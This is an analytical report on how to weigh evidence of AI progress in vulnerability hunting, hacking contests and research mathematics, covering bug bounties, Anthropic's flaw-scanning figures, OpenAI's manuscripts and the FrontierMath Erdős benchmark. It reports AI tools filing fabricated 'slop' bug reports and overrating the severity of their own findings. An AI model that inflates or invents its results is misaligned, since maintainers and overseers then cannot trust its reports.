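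DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task, but the cost per flaw was much higher. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real. A single team might spend less per flaw, since much of the money paid for different teams to find the same things. The $5,000 excludes the cost of the engineers who spent up to two years building the systems.

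Many of the planted flaws were not very hard to find. Under laboratory conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with a standard automated testing technique that uses no language model. They conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques could have finished in the top three. Reliability explains most of the gap between the winner, Team Atlanta (392.8 points), and the runner-up, Trail of Bits (219.4). Still, six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that the standard technique missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to the language models.

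The scores therefore mostly measure how well people had engineered the systems. Two smaller findings are more relevant to automated research. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that nobody had adapted for the contest, repaired 33 of the 63 flaws for about $120 in total when given an input that triggered each one. The fourth-place team had AI write more than 90% of its code, which is a small example of AI helping to build a competitive AI system, although people chose the design.

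DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in further prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out the full amount, it spent about $17,000 per flaw.

### AI in hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text. Anthropic reports that in April 2025 Claude solved no puzzles in the qualifying round for DEF CON, one of the hardest such contests. That June it entered a contest for teams from technology companies and solved 13 of the 30 puzzles in the first hour, putting it fourth. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th of about 180. The same year, AI agents beat most of their human competitors in two tournaments organised by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, according to The Decoder's *AI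 agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

The cleanest comparison of teams with and without AI comes from November 2025, when the training company Hack The Box gave both the same 36 puzzles. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that teams using AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams the ratio was only 1.69, so AI seems to have helped ordinary competitors much more than the best ones. The best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best human teams, but a human team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI team solved 32.

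In July 2026 an AI system reached the finals of Codegate, a leading hacking contest in South Korea, for the first time. Newsway's *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026) treats its 18th-place finish in the general division as a sign that AI has not yet overtaken people. But the article also says that strategies for combining several AI models decided who won, so the AI system was working alone against people who were working with AI.

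Scores from people working without AI are becoming hard to find. In Hack The Box's main contest of 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every puzzle, up from three in 2025, and the median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26 hours two years earlier. The puzzles and the field of competitors had also changed, and Pogorelec notes that it's impossible to tell from the data how much of the difference is due to AI.

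The contests are also changing in response to AI, which makes them less useful for measuring it. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes easier contests where so many teams solve everything that speed decides the winner. Speed, in turn, depends on how much a team can spend on agents and processors. LakeCTF, run at the Swiss university EPFL, has banned AI completely, and most major contests partly ban it. A forecaster comparing AI with people over several years may be left with contests that either measure budgets or exclude AI.

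According to Include Security, AI still couldn't solve most of the puzzles at the hardest contests by itself in April 2026. On 2 December, however, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. Beating a cyber range is not the same as beating a human team, but the newest models are probably much stronger than the contest results from the spring and summer suggest.

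### Why a bounty is a costly check

Before paying a bounty, a company has to confirm that the flaw is real and new and judge how serious it is. Rejecting the report would save the money, so a payment is good evidence that the flaw is genuine. A larger payment is stronger evidence, because the company presumably checks more carefully before making it. Sophos, a security company, pays up to $80,000. The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions, paid a little over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws between 2019 and mid-2025, or about $1,100 each.

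In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for many companies. It had submitted more than 1,000 reports in a few months, according to *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* (Abdullahi, 2025). *The top hacker in America is an AI bot* (The Donut, 2025) puts the number at about 1,060 in 90 days. Of these, 54 were rated critical and 242 high in severity, while more than 70% were rated lower or not rated.

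The leaderboard gives more points for serious flaws, but the points add up, so many minor flaws can outscore a few serious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critical flaw earns 50 points and a minor one earns 10. Over three months, a machine that finds 50 minor flaws gets 500 points, while a person who finds four critical ones gets 200, even if the machine could never have found any of those four. XBOW's rank shows that it could find acceptable flaws on a scale no person could match, but it is little evidence of whether XBOW could find what the best people find.

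NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* explains that XBOW's developers used fixed, non-AI checks to confirm that flaws were real, rather than relying on a language model's opinion. This probably did a lot to keep XBOW's reports acceptable. NYU credits the system with 285 vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the number of reports, so the size of the achievement depends on whether one counts reports or credited vulnerabilities.

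In August 2025, Waisman announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that XBOW had reached first place worldwide on HackerOne's leaderboard. He considered the question of whether AI could match human security researchers answered, and said the company would now focus on testing customers' software before release. That makes commercial sense, but once XBOW stops competing, the leaderboard can't be used to track how its performance changes.

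### From false reports to a flood of real ones

Cheap AI also produced many worthless reports. In July 2025, curl's lead developer estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that about 20% of that year's bug bounty submissions were "AI slop", plausible-looking text about flaws that did not exist. Only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

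By April the slop had almost gone. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that nearly all were written with AI, and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at or slightly above the level before AI. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

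The reports sent to curl may have improved because models got better, or because curl stopped paying, which left people hoping for easy money with no reason to submit any. Sophos still pays, and its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says that AI has dramatically reduced the already low proportion of valid reports, which gives some support to the second explanation. Both are probably right, since Sophos still has the problem despite better models, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain why so many reports became correct.

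By November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as its bug bounty had found in more than six years. Checking the reports strained the maintainers. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that he was receiving more than one report a day and working more than he ever had. In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports so that they could rest. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how they shortened a release cycle that autumn to fix one serious flaw, and included 21 other security fixes in the release.

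### Claude Mythos and the maintainers

In November 2024, a single software flaw found by AI was still newsworthy. Google reported that month that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that the developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Cloudflare and Mozilla each found hundreds this way, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. These counts deserve some trust because the companies were admitting defects in their own products.

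Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software for flaws and has published running totals. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's first update on the project and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces the totals for 22 May. The later figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) as of 2 November.

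| Stage | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because Mythos had rated all the flaws checked by May as high or critical. People had checked only about a sixth of the candidates by November, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the process. Most of the reports that maintainers received (3,225) had not been independently checked before they were sent, so the 94.2% doesn't apply to them.

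Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the May data because so few of the flaws had been patched. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its accompanying public ledger. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. It also listed 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. In 18 cases, the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

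The small number of patches is only weak evidence that the reports were wrong, because volunteers who receive more reports than they can handle will leave many real flaws unfixed for months. But a reader who wants to be sure a flaw mattered has to wait for the patch, and Anthropic calls patches a more reliable but lagging indicator. The count of candidate flaws rises sooner, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

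The ledger is nevertheless a good idea that other fields could copy. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that the company hasn't changed the details. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Garrity could count them. An AI company could do the same with attempted proofs. It could still leave failures off the list, as Anthropic does with candidates it doesn't plan to report, but it could no longer quietly drop a claim after making it.

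### How 94% and 11% can both be right

The results for curl look very different from the 94.2% in Anthropic's figures. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's code, and it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). In November Anthropic's scanning service sent them 45 more reports, and they accepted five (11%) as vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no effect on security, and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

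Of the November reports, 41 (91%) identified a real flaw in the code, but the AI was wrong to call 36 of those flaws security problems. The 91% is close to the rate the outside firms found. The firms' count of valid findings includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers will probably never fix, whereas curl's 11% includes only the five that its maintainers consider vulnerabilities.

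Curl is an unusually hard case. Its code is among the most heavily tested, other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes before Mythos scanned it, and the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The scanner had also rated 44 of its 45 findings as low in severity. But the same weakness shows up across many projects. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

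Garrity suspects, perhaps rightly, that a security expert could get better ratings out of the model with a carefully written prompt. Some overrating is also reasonable in a scanner, since missing a serious flaw is worse than overrating a trivial one. Even so, these are the clearest figures available on whether AI can judge the importance of its own correct results, and in 2026 it was much worse at judging their importance than at producing them.

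### Finding flaws and doing AI research

Maintainers are in some ways better judges than referees or proof checkers. They know the code, they gain nothing from flattering an AI company, and every report they accept means more work for them. They have also judged so many reports that one can calculate success rates, which isn't possible for a handful of famous theorems.

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of progress, though, because it also depends on how many are left. Stenberg points out that the first AI tools found more bugs in curl than Mythos did partly because the easy ones were still there. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, the count will eventually fall even as the models improve. The count can also rise without any improvement in the models if more people run the same tools. A contest with newly planted flaws avoids both problems.

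Each previously unreported flaw that AI finds is technically a novel result, but usually a modest one. As of May 2026, Stenberg had seen AI report only new instances of familiar mistakes, not new kinds of vulnerability. This doesn't make the work less useful, since most human security researchers also spend their time on familiar mistakes. But a thousand such flaws are weaker evidence of original thinking than one theorem that needed a new idea.

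The work also gives much faster feedback than a training run. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems submitted a patch after 45 minutes on average, and an organiser's program could test whether it worked. Some AI research resembles security research, since developers of a language model also have to find mistakes in large amounts of code. But a mistake in training code often makes the finished model slightly worse without crashing anything. If an AI gave a laboratory a list of 45 suspected mistakes and 41 were real, someone would still have to decide which ones were worth an expensive training run to investigate.

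## Discounting for selection, human help and earlier work

The public evidence on AI in mathematics is skewed, but mostly in known directions, so readers can partly correct for it. In the essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao writes that much of this evidence suffers from severe reporting bias: "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that reports often omit the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding (the help and tools that people put around the model), the computing power used, and how far the earlier literature had contaminated the problem.

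Tao also offers a template for claims about AI's mathematical ability: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank to fill in. A typical announcement specifies the task, because a famous problem makes a good headline, but omits the rest.

### What selection does to the evidence

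Invented numbers show how much the missing attempts matter. Let *H* again be the hypothesis that AI will automate AI research within three years, with a prior probability of 20%. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving any given famous problem if *H* is true and a 0.5% chance if *H* is false. If a company names one problem in advance, tries only that one and solves it, the likelihood ratio is 4. But if it tries *n* problems and makes an announcement whenever it has solved at least one, the ratio is

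(1 − 0.98ⁿ) / (1 − 0.995ⁿ),

which falls towards 1 as *n* grows.

| Problems tried (invented) | Chance of an announcement if *H* | Chance if not *H* | Likelihood ratio | Probability of *H* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 2.2 | 35% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.1 | 21% |

With 500 attempts, the company would very probably have something to announce either way, so the announcement hardly bears on *H*.

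The company can fix this by publishing the number of attempts. Ten solutions from 500 attempts is the expected result at a 2% success rate, whereas a 0.5% rate would give two or three. The likelihood ratio would be about 600 if the attempts were independent. Because the same model makes all of them, a sensible reader would use a far smaller ratio, though still one much higher than 1.1.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

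On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model. Unusually, it also published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. Liu counts 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI listed itself as the author and named no people. The claims include a result on Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line segment in every direction) in four dimensions, and a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which confines the zeros of the zeta function to a narrower strip than anyone had proved before. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying of the latter, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

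A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Liu reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts within days. Hardly anyone could have read much of the release by the time of the withdrawals, so the withdrawal rate of 0.4% may understate the share of manuscripts with serious errors.

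A closer check of 11 of OpenAI's manuscripts found many more mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, the agent used for the check. One part of OSVerify splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and proposes possible errors in each. Another part judges whether each proposed error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. In all 11 manuscripts, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Liu, who helped to develop OSVerify, says that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions still held after revision.

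If the 11 had been a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least three-quarters of the manuscripts contained such a mistake. But the 11 all claimed progress on central problems, so they may not be typical. Papers by humans also contain many repairable mistakes. The finding is stronger evidence against the model's autonomy than against the correctness of its theorems, since someone else's system had to find the errors.

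The number of failed attempts also affects how far one should trust the successes. OpenAI presumably had some way of deciding which of the 4,000 attempts had worked, and no such filter is perfect. Nie and colleagues give a formula for how many candidates an expert has to review for each correct one that gets through:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*pk*),

where *p* is the share of candidates that are correct, *r* is the share of wrong ones that the filter rejects, and *k* is the share of correct ones that it keeps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model really solved 300 of 4,000 problems and that the filter is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It then passes 285 correct solutions and 185 wrong ones. The expert reviews about 1.65 candidates for each correct one, and nearly four in ten of the published results are wrong. So few withdrawals suggest that OpenAI's filter was much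 better than this, or that the model could often tell when it had failed. They may also mean that nobody has found the bad ones yet.

### From 4,000 problems to a success rate

If each of the 372 families corresponds to one of the 4,000 problems attempted, the success rate is at most 9.3%. It is lower if some results are wrong or only make progress on a problem without settling it. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18%, but this is the wrong calculation because several manuscripts can belong to one family.

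A stricter count would include only machine-checked results. Lean proofs covered the top-line results of 300 (42%) of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. If formalisation were spread evenly across the families, about 4% of the original problems would have a machine-checked result (0.093 × 0.42). The figure could be as high as 7.5% if the 300 proofs belonged to 300 different families, and lower than 4% if they were concentrated in a few large ones. These figures hold only if the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims.

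Formalisation is unlikely to be spread evenly across the manuscripts, because some results are far harder to formalise than to prove. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's unit-distance proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. The manuscripts without a Lean proof may therefore include some of the deepest results as well as some of the wrong ones. A fair reading is that OpenAI's model produced something worth publishing on perhaps 4% to 9% of the problems. But OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, so this rate would be a poor guide to how the model would do on problems chosen by someone else.

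Even 4% is high if most of these were problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve. Producing the results was also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of roughly three hours of thinking per result by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family. That is over ten times OpenAI's figure but still less than a working week. By comparison, TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its Navier–Stokes result in September.

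### What the $2,000 paid for

On 1 August 2026, two months before the large release, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of its model Astra. They include better limits on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, under which certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read this as the cost of each result, but OpenAI's wording makes it the total for all ten, or about $200 per result.

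The $2,000 figure is an estimate at the public price of Sol, another OpenAI model, not what the company spent. It covers the search for the ten solutions. OpenAI describes the writing and formalisation as later steps, in which people worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts totalling nearly 250 pages, and the model formalised each argument in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the figure also excludes training the model and the surrounding human work. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" but, as Willison noticed, did not disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution, which may be the biggest omission.

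The October figures allow a rough correction. If Astra succeeded on at most 9.3% of the problems it tried, and failures cost as much as successes, the search would have cost at least $21,500, more than ten times the headline figure. That would still be a bargain, since an academic mathematician's salary for three months could easily come to as much. So the search is cheap even after heavy discounting, but the total cost might not be low, because expert checking and writing are expensive and don't get cheaper just because tokens do.

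### When the answer was already in print

A model can get credit for discovering a result that it only found in the literature. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that it had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding a paper that Bloom had missed is useful work, so Futurism's *Do the Math* was too harsh in accusing the model of copying someone else's homework. But the episode is evidence of skill at searching the literature, and it produced no novel results.

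In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle system formalised them in Lean. According to Liu, one of the problems, Problem 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is hard to tell whether the model had seen a solution in training or solved the problem itself.

Some of the main ideas behind the new theorems in the August results came from earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. Miller accused the company of running "roughshod over the work of others". Another result answered a long-standing question by proving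 that non-sofic groups exist. A sofic group is one that simpler, finite groups can approximate in a particular way. The key step in the proof combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019.

OpenAI originally said there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade, but it later changed the wording. A spokesperson said the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give proper credit but the people handling its publicity did not care about complete accuracy.

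How much to discount the group theory result is a matter of judgement. By Gowers's measure, the two papers supply some of the hints an expert would have needed, so the model contributed less than the headline suggested. But the second paper had been public for seven years without anyone else making the connection. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote that paper, called the model's argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

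### Ideas that were never published

Unpublished work is harder to account for because outsiders can't look it up. Liu notes that researchers suggested key ideas in the August results may have come from their unpublished work. *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* reports Thom's concern that conversations he and his colleagues had with ChatGPT before OpenAI's announcement may have contributed to the result.

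Thom spoke up days after the dispute over Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster had used Codex in his work with Alpöge, and says he asked OpenAI about training and got no answer. In a public reply reported by Live Science, OpenAI denied that its employees or agents had seen the pair's work by any means before its release, but said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these tools for unpublished discoveries.

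OpenAI's reply is candid, but we still can't tell how much to discount the result. None of this shows that a leak occurred, and one conversation among a vast number may not have affected the model. De-identification protects users, but it presumably also makes it harder for OpenAI to check whether a particular idea got into the training data. The few people close to solving a famous problem are the most likely to discuss it with a chatbot, so the risk of a leak is greatest for famous problems.

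The "AlphaZero Test", which the mathematician Peter Sarnak proposed in 2026, could avoid the issue. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the test would ask a theorem prover to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep statement about number theory with an elementary formulation, without access to any outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s with some of the most sophisticated mathematics of his time. The test may be too strict for forecasting, since human researchers also rely on the literature.

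A model working on an AI company's own research would be supposed to know about colleagues' unpublished ideas and would be free to finish them. Leaked ideas therefore weaken the case that a model can come up with ideas by itself much more than the case that it could speed up a laboratory whose researchers already have ideas.

### How much did people help?

Tao maintains a public register of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which distinguishes between finding an old solution, formalising a known proof and producing a new one. This distinction prevents the mistake of October 2025. But Tao writes in his essay that the Erdős problems website contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for many of them. In several cases, the submitters said they weren't qualified to judge the proofs.

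Erdős Problem 728 shows how much detail an entry needs. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a proof for it in January 2026. Tao wrote at the time that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on an initial attempt. Liu describes it as an open but minor problem that was solved with known methods. It is roughly true that AI solved an open problem by itself, but a reader told only that will imagine a more significant result.

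The team behind Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for mathematical research, proposed a way to report such cases in February 2026. It grades autonomy and importance separately. Autonomy has three grades: mainly human work, collaboration, and essentially autonomous work by AI. Importance ranges from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. Problem 728 would rate high on autonomy and low on importance. The Riemann proof would rate as a landmark, but as a collaboration because Alpöge chose the approach. The team also proposed human–AI interaction cards, short records of the main prompts and responses that led to a result, so readers can judge the grade themselves.

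A card would be useful even for a result from a single prompt, because a hint as valuable as Gowers's first one for the unit-distance problem would take only half a sentence of the prompt.

Cards could still miss the help that people give by building the software around a model before the work starts. Liu describes an experiment with Pharos, a system that runs several copies of GPT-6 Astra as a research group and keeps a shared record of verified facts. Three mathematicians had failed to get an algebraic proof of a known theorem from Astra in its ordinary web interface, even after many rounds of mathematical guidance. Pharos found one in just under 20 hours with nobody intervening, but the run depended on months of design work by people who knew how mathematicians organise a project. Whether to count that design work as human help depends on the question. For forecasting, the software should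 probably count as part of the AI, because a company can reuse it at almost no cost.

### What mathematicians asked the companies to do

In September 2026 nine prominent researchers, including Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, began advising AI companies on how to release mathematical results. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI says its members take no payment for the work. After OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details, the group asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received more than 600 replies.

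AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It asks companies with significant results to release them responsibly and to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other researchers can't use.

OpenAI followed some of this advice in October. Its release included rules for revising and citing the manuscripts, many Lean proofs, estimates of computing power, the number of problems attempted, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. The company declined to stop testing its internal models on mathematics, saying that this helps it develop better tools for science.

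Forecasters have their own reason to agree with OpenAI on that last point. A company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, so results from them give the earliest warning. But forecasters can learn little from those results unless the company also reports its failures.

### A checklist, applied to the non-sofic group

The table applies six questions to the August result on non-sofic groups.

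| Question | Answer for this result |
|---|---|
| Is it correct? | OpenAI supplied a Lean certificate, and specialists studied the argument. Little discount. |
| Is it new? | The theorem is new. The key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. |
| Could unpublished work have leaked into training? | Thom thinks it may have. Outsiders can't check. |
| How many problems did the model try? | Unknown. OpenAI published a selection of ten successes. |
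| What did people do? | They chose the problem and helped to write the manuscript. OpenAI says the model generated the argument. Willison asked for the prompts. |
| What did it cost? | About $200 in tokens on average, excluding failures, staff and training. |

The invented model, with its chances of 2% and 0.5%, can turn the answers into a weight. At face value, the result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of *H* from 20% to 50%. If OpenAI tried 100 comparable problems, which is a guess, the ratio falls to 2.2. A further assumption is a 20% chance that leaked ideas would have given the company a success to announce whether or not *H* is true. The chance of an announcement is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.87, or about 89%, if *H* is true, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.39, or about 52%, if it is false. The ratio falls to 1.7, and the probability of *H* rises only to 30%.

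The answer depends on these guesses, and someone who thinks a leak very unlikely should end up nearer 35%. In this example, the unknown number of attempts matters more than the possible leak, although the leak attracted more attention. A company could also clear up the number of attempts more easily, by publishing it.

### Discounting too much

A reader who applies all these discounts to every announcement may miss a real change. Each of the ten August results looks weaker on inspection, but if a company that had no such results a year earlier can now choose ten to announce, something has improved. Although selection can explain why the announcements are flattering, it can't easily explain why they keep getting better, unless the companies are also trying many more problems each time.

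Broader data, not selected by any AI company, also show rapid change. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) examined all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The share whose authors reported a substantive contribution from AI, such as constructing part of a proof, rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August. Authors may have become more open about using AI, since a declaration by mathematicians in June urged them to disclose it. But a tenfold rise in under six months is too large for greater disclosure alone to explain, and the true share would be higher if some authors did not report their use of AI.

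The same papers contain 717 records of named open problems, 510 of which the authors described as fully resolved. Jin and colleagues used an AI model to extract these descriptions and did not check the mathematics, so this count should also be discounted. They found 1,225 papers in which AI helped to construct proofs and 146 in which it helped to formulate problems. This fits the view that AI's ability to choose problems lags behind its ability to solve them, though authors may be slower to ask for help with choosing problems because they enjoy it.

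Autonomy is also the wrong thing to measure when predicting how fast research will go. When experts gave Pharos hints at the start, it found the same proof in under 12 hours instead of nearly 20. That is only one run of each kind, but a laboratory would gladly accept the faster, less autonomous version. People can also build on AI results, and a register of only what AI had done alone would leave out their work. By the beginning of August, OpenAI could list five papers by mathematicians that followed up its May unit-distance disproof, including one that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

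It is still unclear whether AI has sped up mathematics as a whole. Jin and colleagues counted 6,464 mathematics papers in July, up 23% from 5,265 in March. Papers with a disclosed substantive contribution from AI account for about a third of the increase. The rest could come from seasonal variation, undisclosed AI use, or people rushing to write up their own results before a model finds them.

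## Tests on problems fixed in advance

If an outsider chooses the problems before any model tries them and publishes every result, readers know how many problems the models failed to solve. If the outsider also runs the models, with the same instructions and budget for each, no mathematician can steer them and readers know the cost. FrontierMath Erdős did this in 2026 with open problems, and the best model solved 3% of them. First Proof did something similar in its second round with ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and the best system solved six.

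### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026. It consists of 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open on his website. Adamczewski and Bloom (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026) present the benchmark as a response to Tao's complaints about unreported failures, costs and human help. They also complain that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

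Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark. Its problems vary enormously in difficulty, and many that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. For this list he picked the open problems he considered hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty, so the list includes questions that specialists have failed to answer for decades, such as how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the list has a separate conjecture for each. Because of this and one other split, the 68 conjectures cover 65 problems.

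A model receives each conjecture as a formal statement in Lean and has to prove or disprove it. It gets one attempt, which ends after $300 or 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use computer algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, then checks the result on a separate system that the model can't access.

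How faithfully each formal statement matches the original problem depends partly on its source. Fifty came from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Astra, tested before its release, resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other models resolved none. The results don't include models released since then.

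One of Astra's two successes, Problem 74, concerns infinite networks that are nearly bipartite. If one deletes a few of the links between any *n* points in such a network, those points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that colouring such a network so that linked points have different colours might still require infinitely many colours. Astra showed that three colours are enough if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough with *n*. This took 15 hours and cost $218. The other success, a proof of a conjecture about the prime factors of sums, took 16 hours and cost $247.

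### The solution that didn't count

In the same run, Astra also resolved a third conjecture, arguably the most famous of the three. Problem 1 is about how small the largest of *n* positive whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different total. The first *n* powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that nobody could improve on this by more than a constant factor. He posed the problem in 1931, when he was 18, and later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that sets can beat the powers of two by any chosen factor if *n* is large enough.

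Epoch AI excluded this result because it cost $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software priced its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that cost less than $300.

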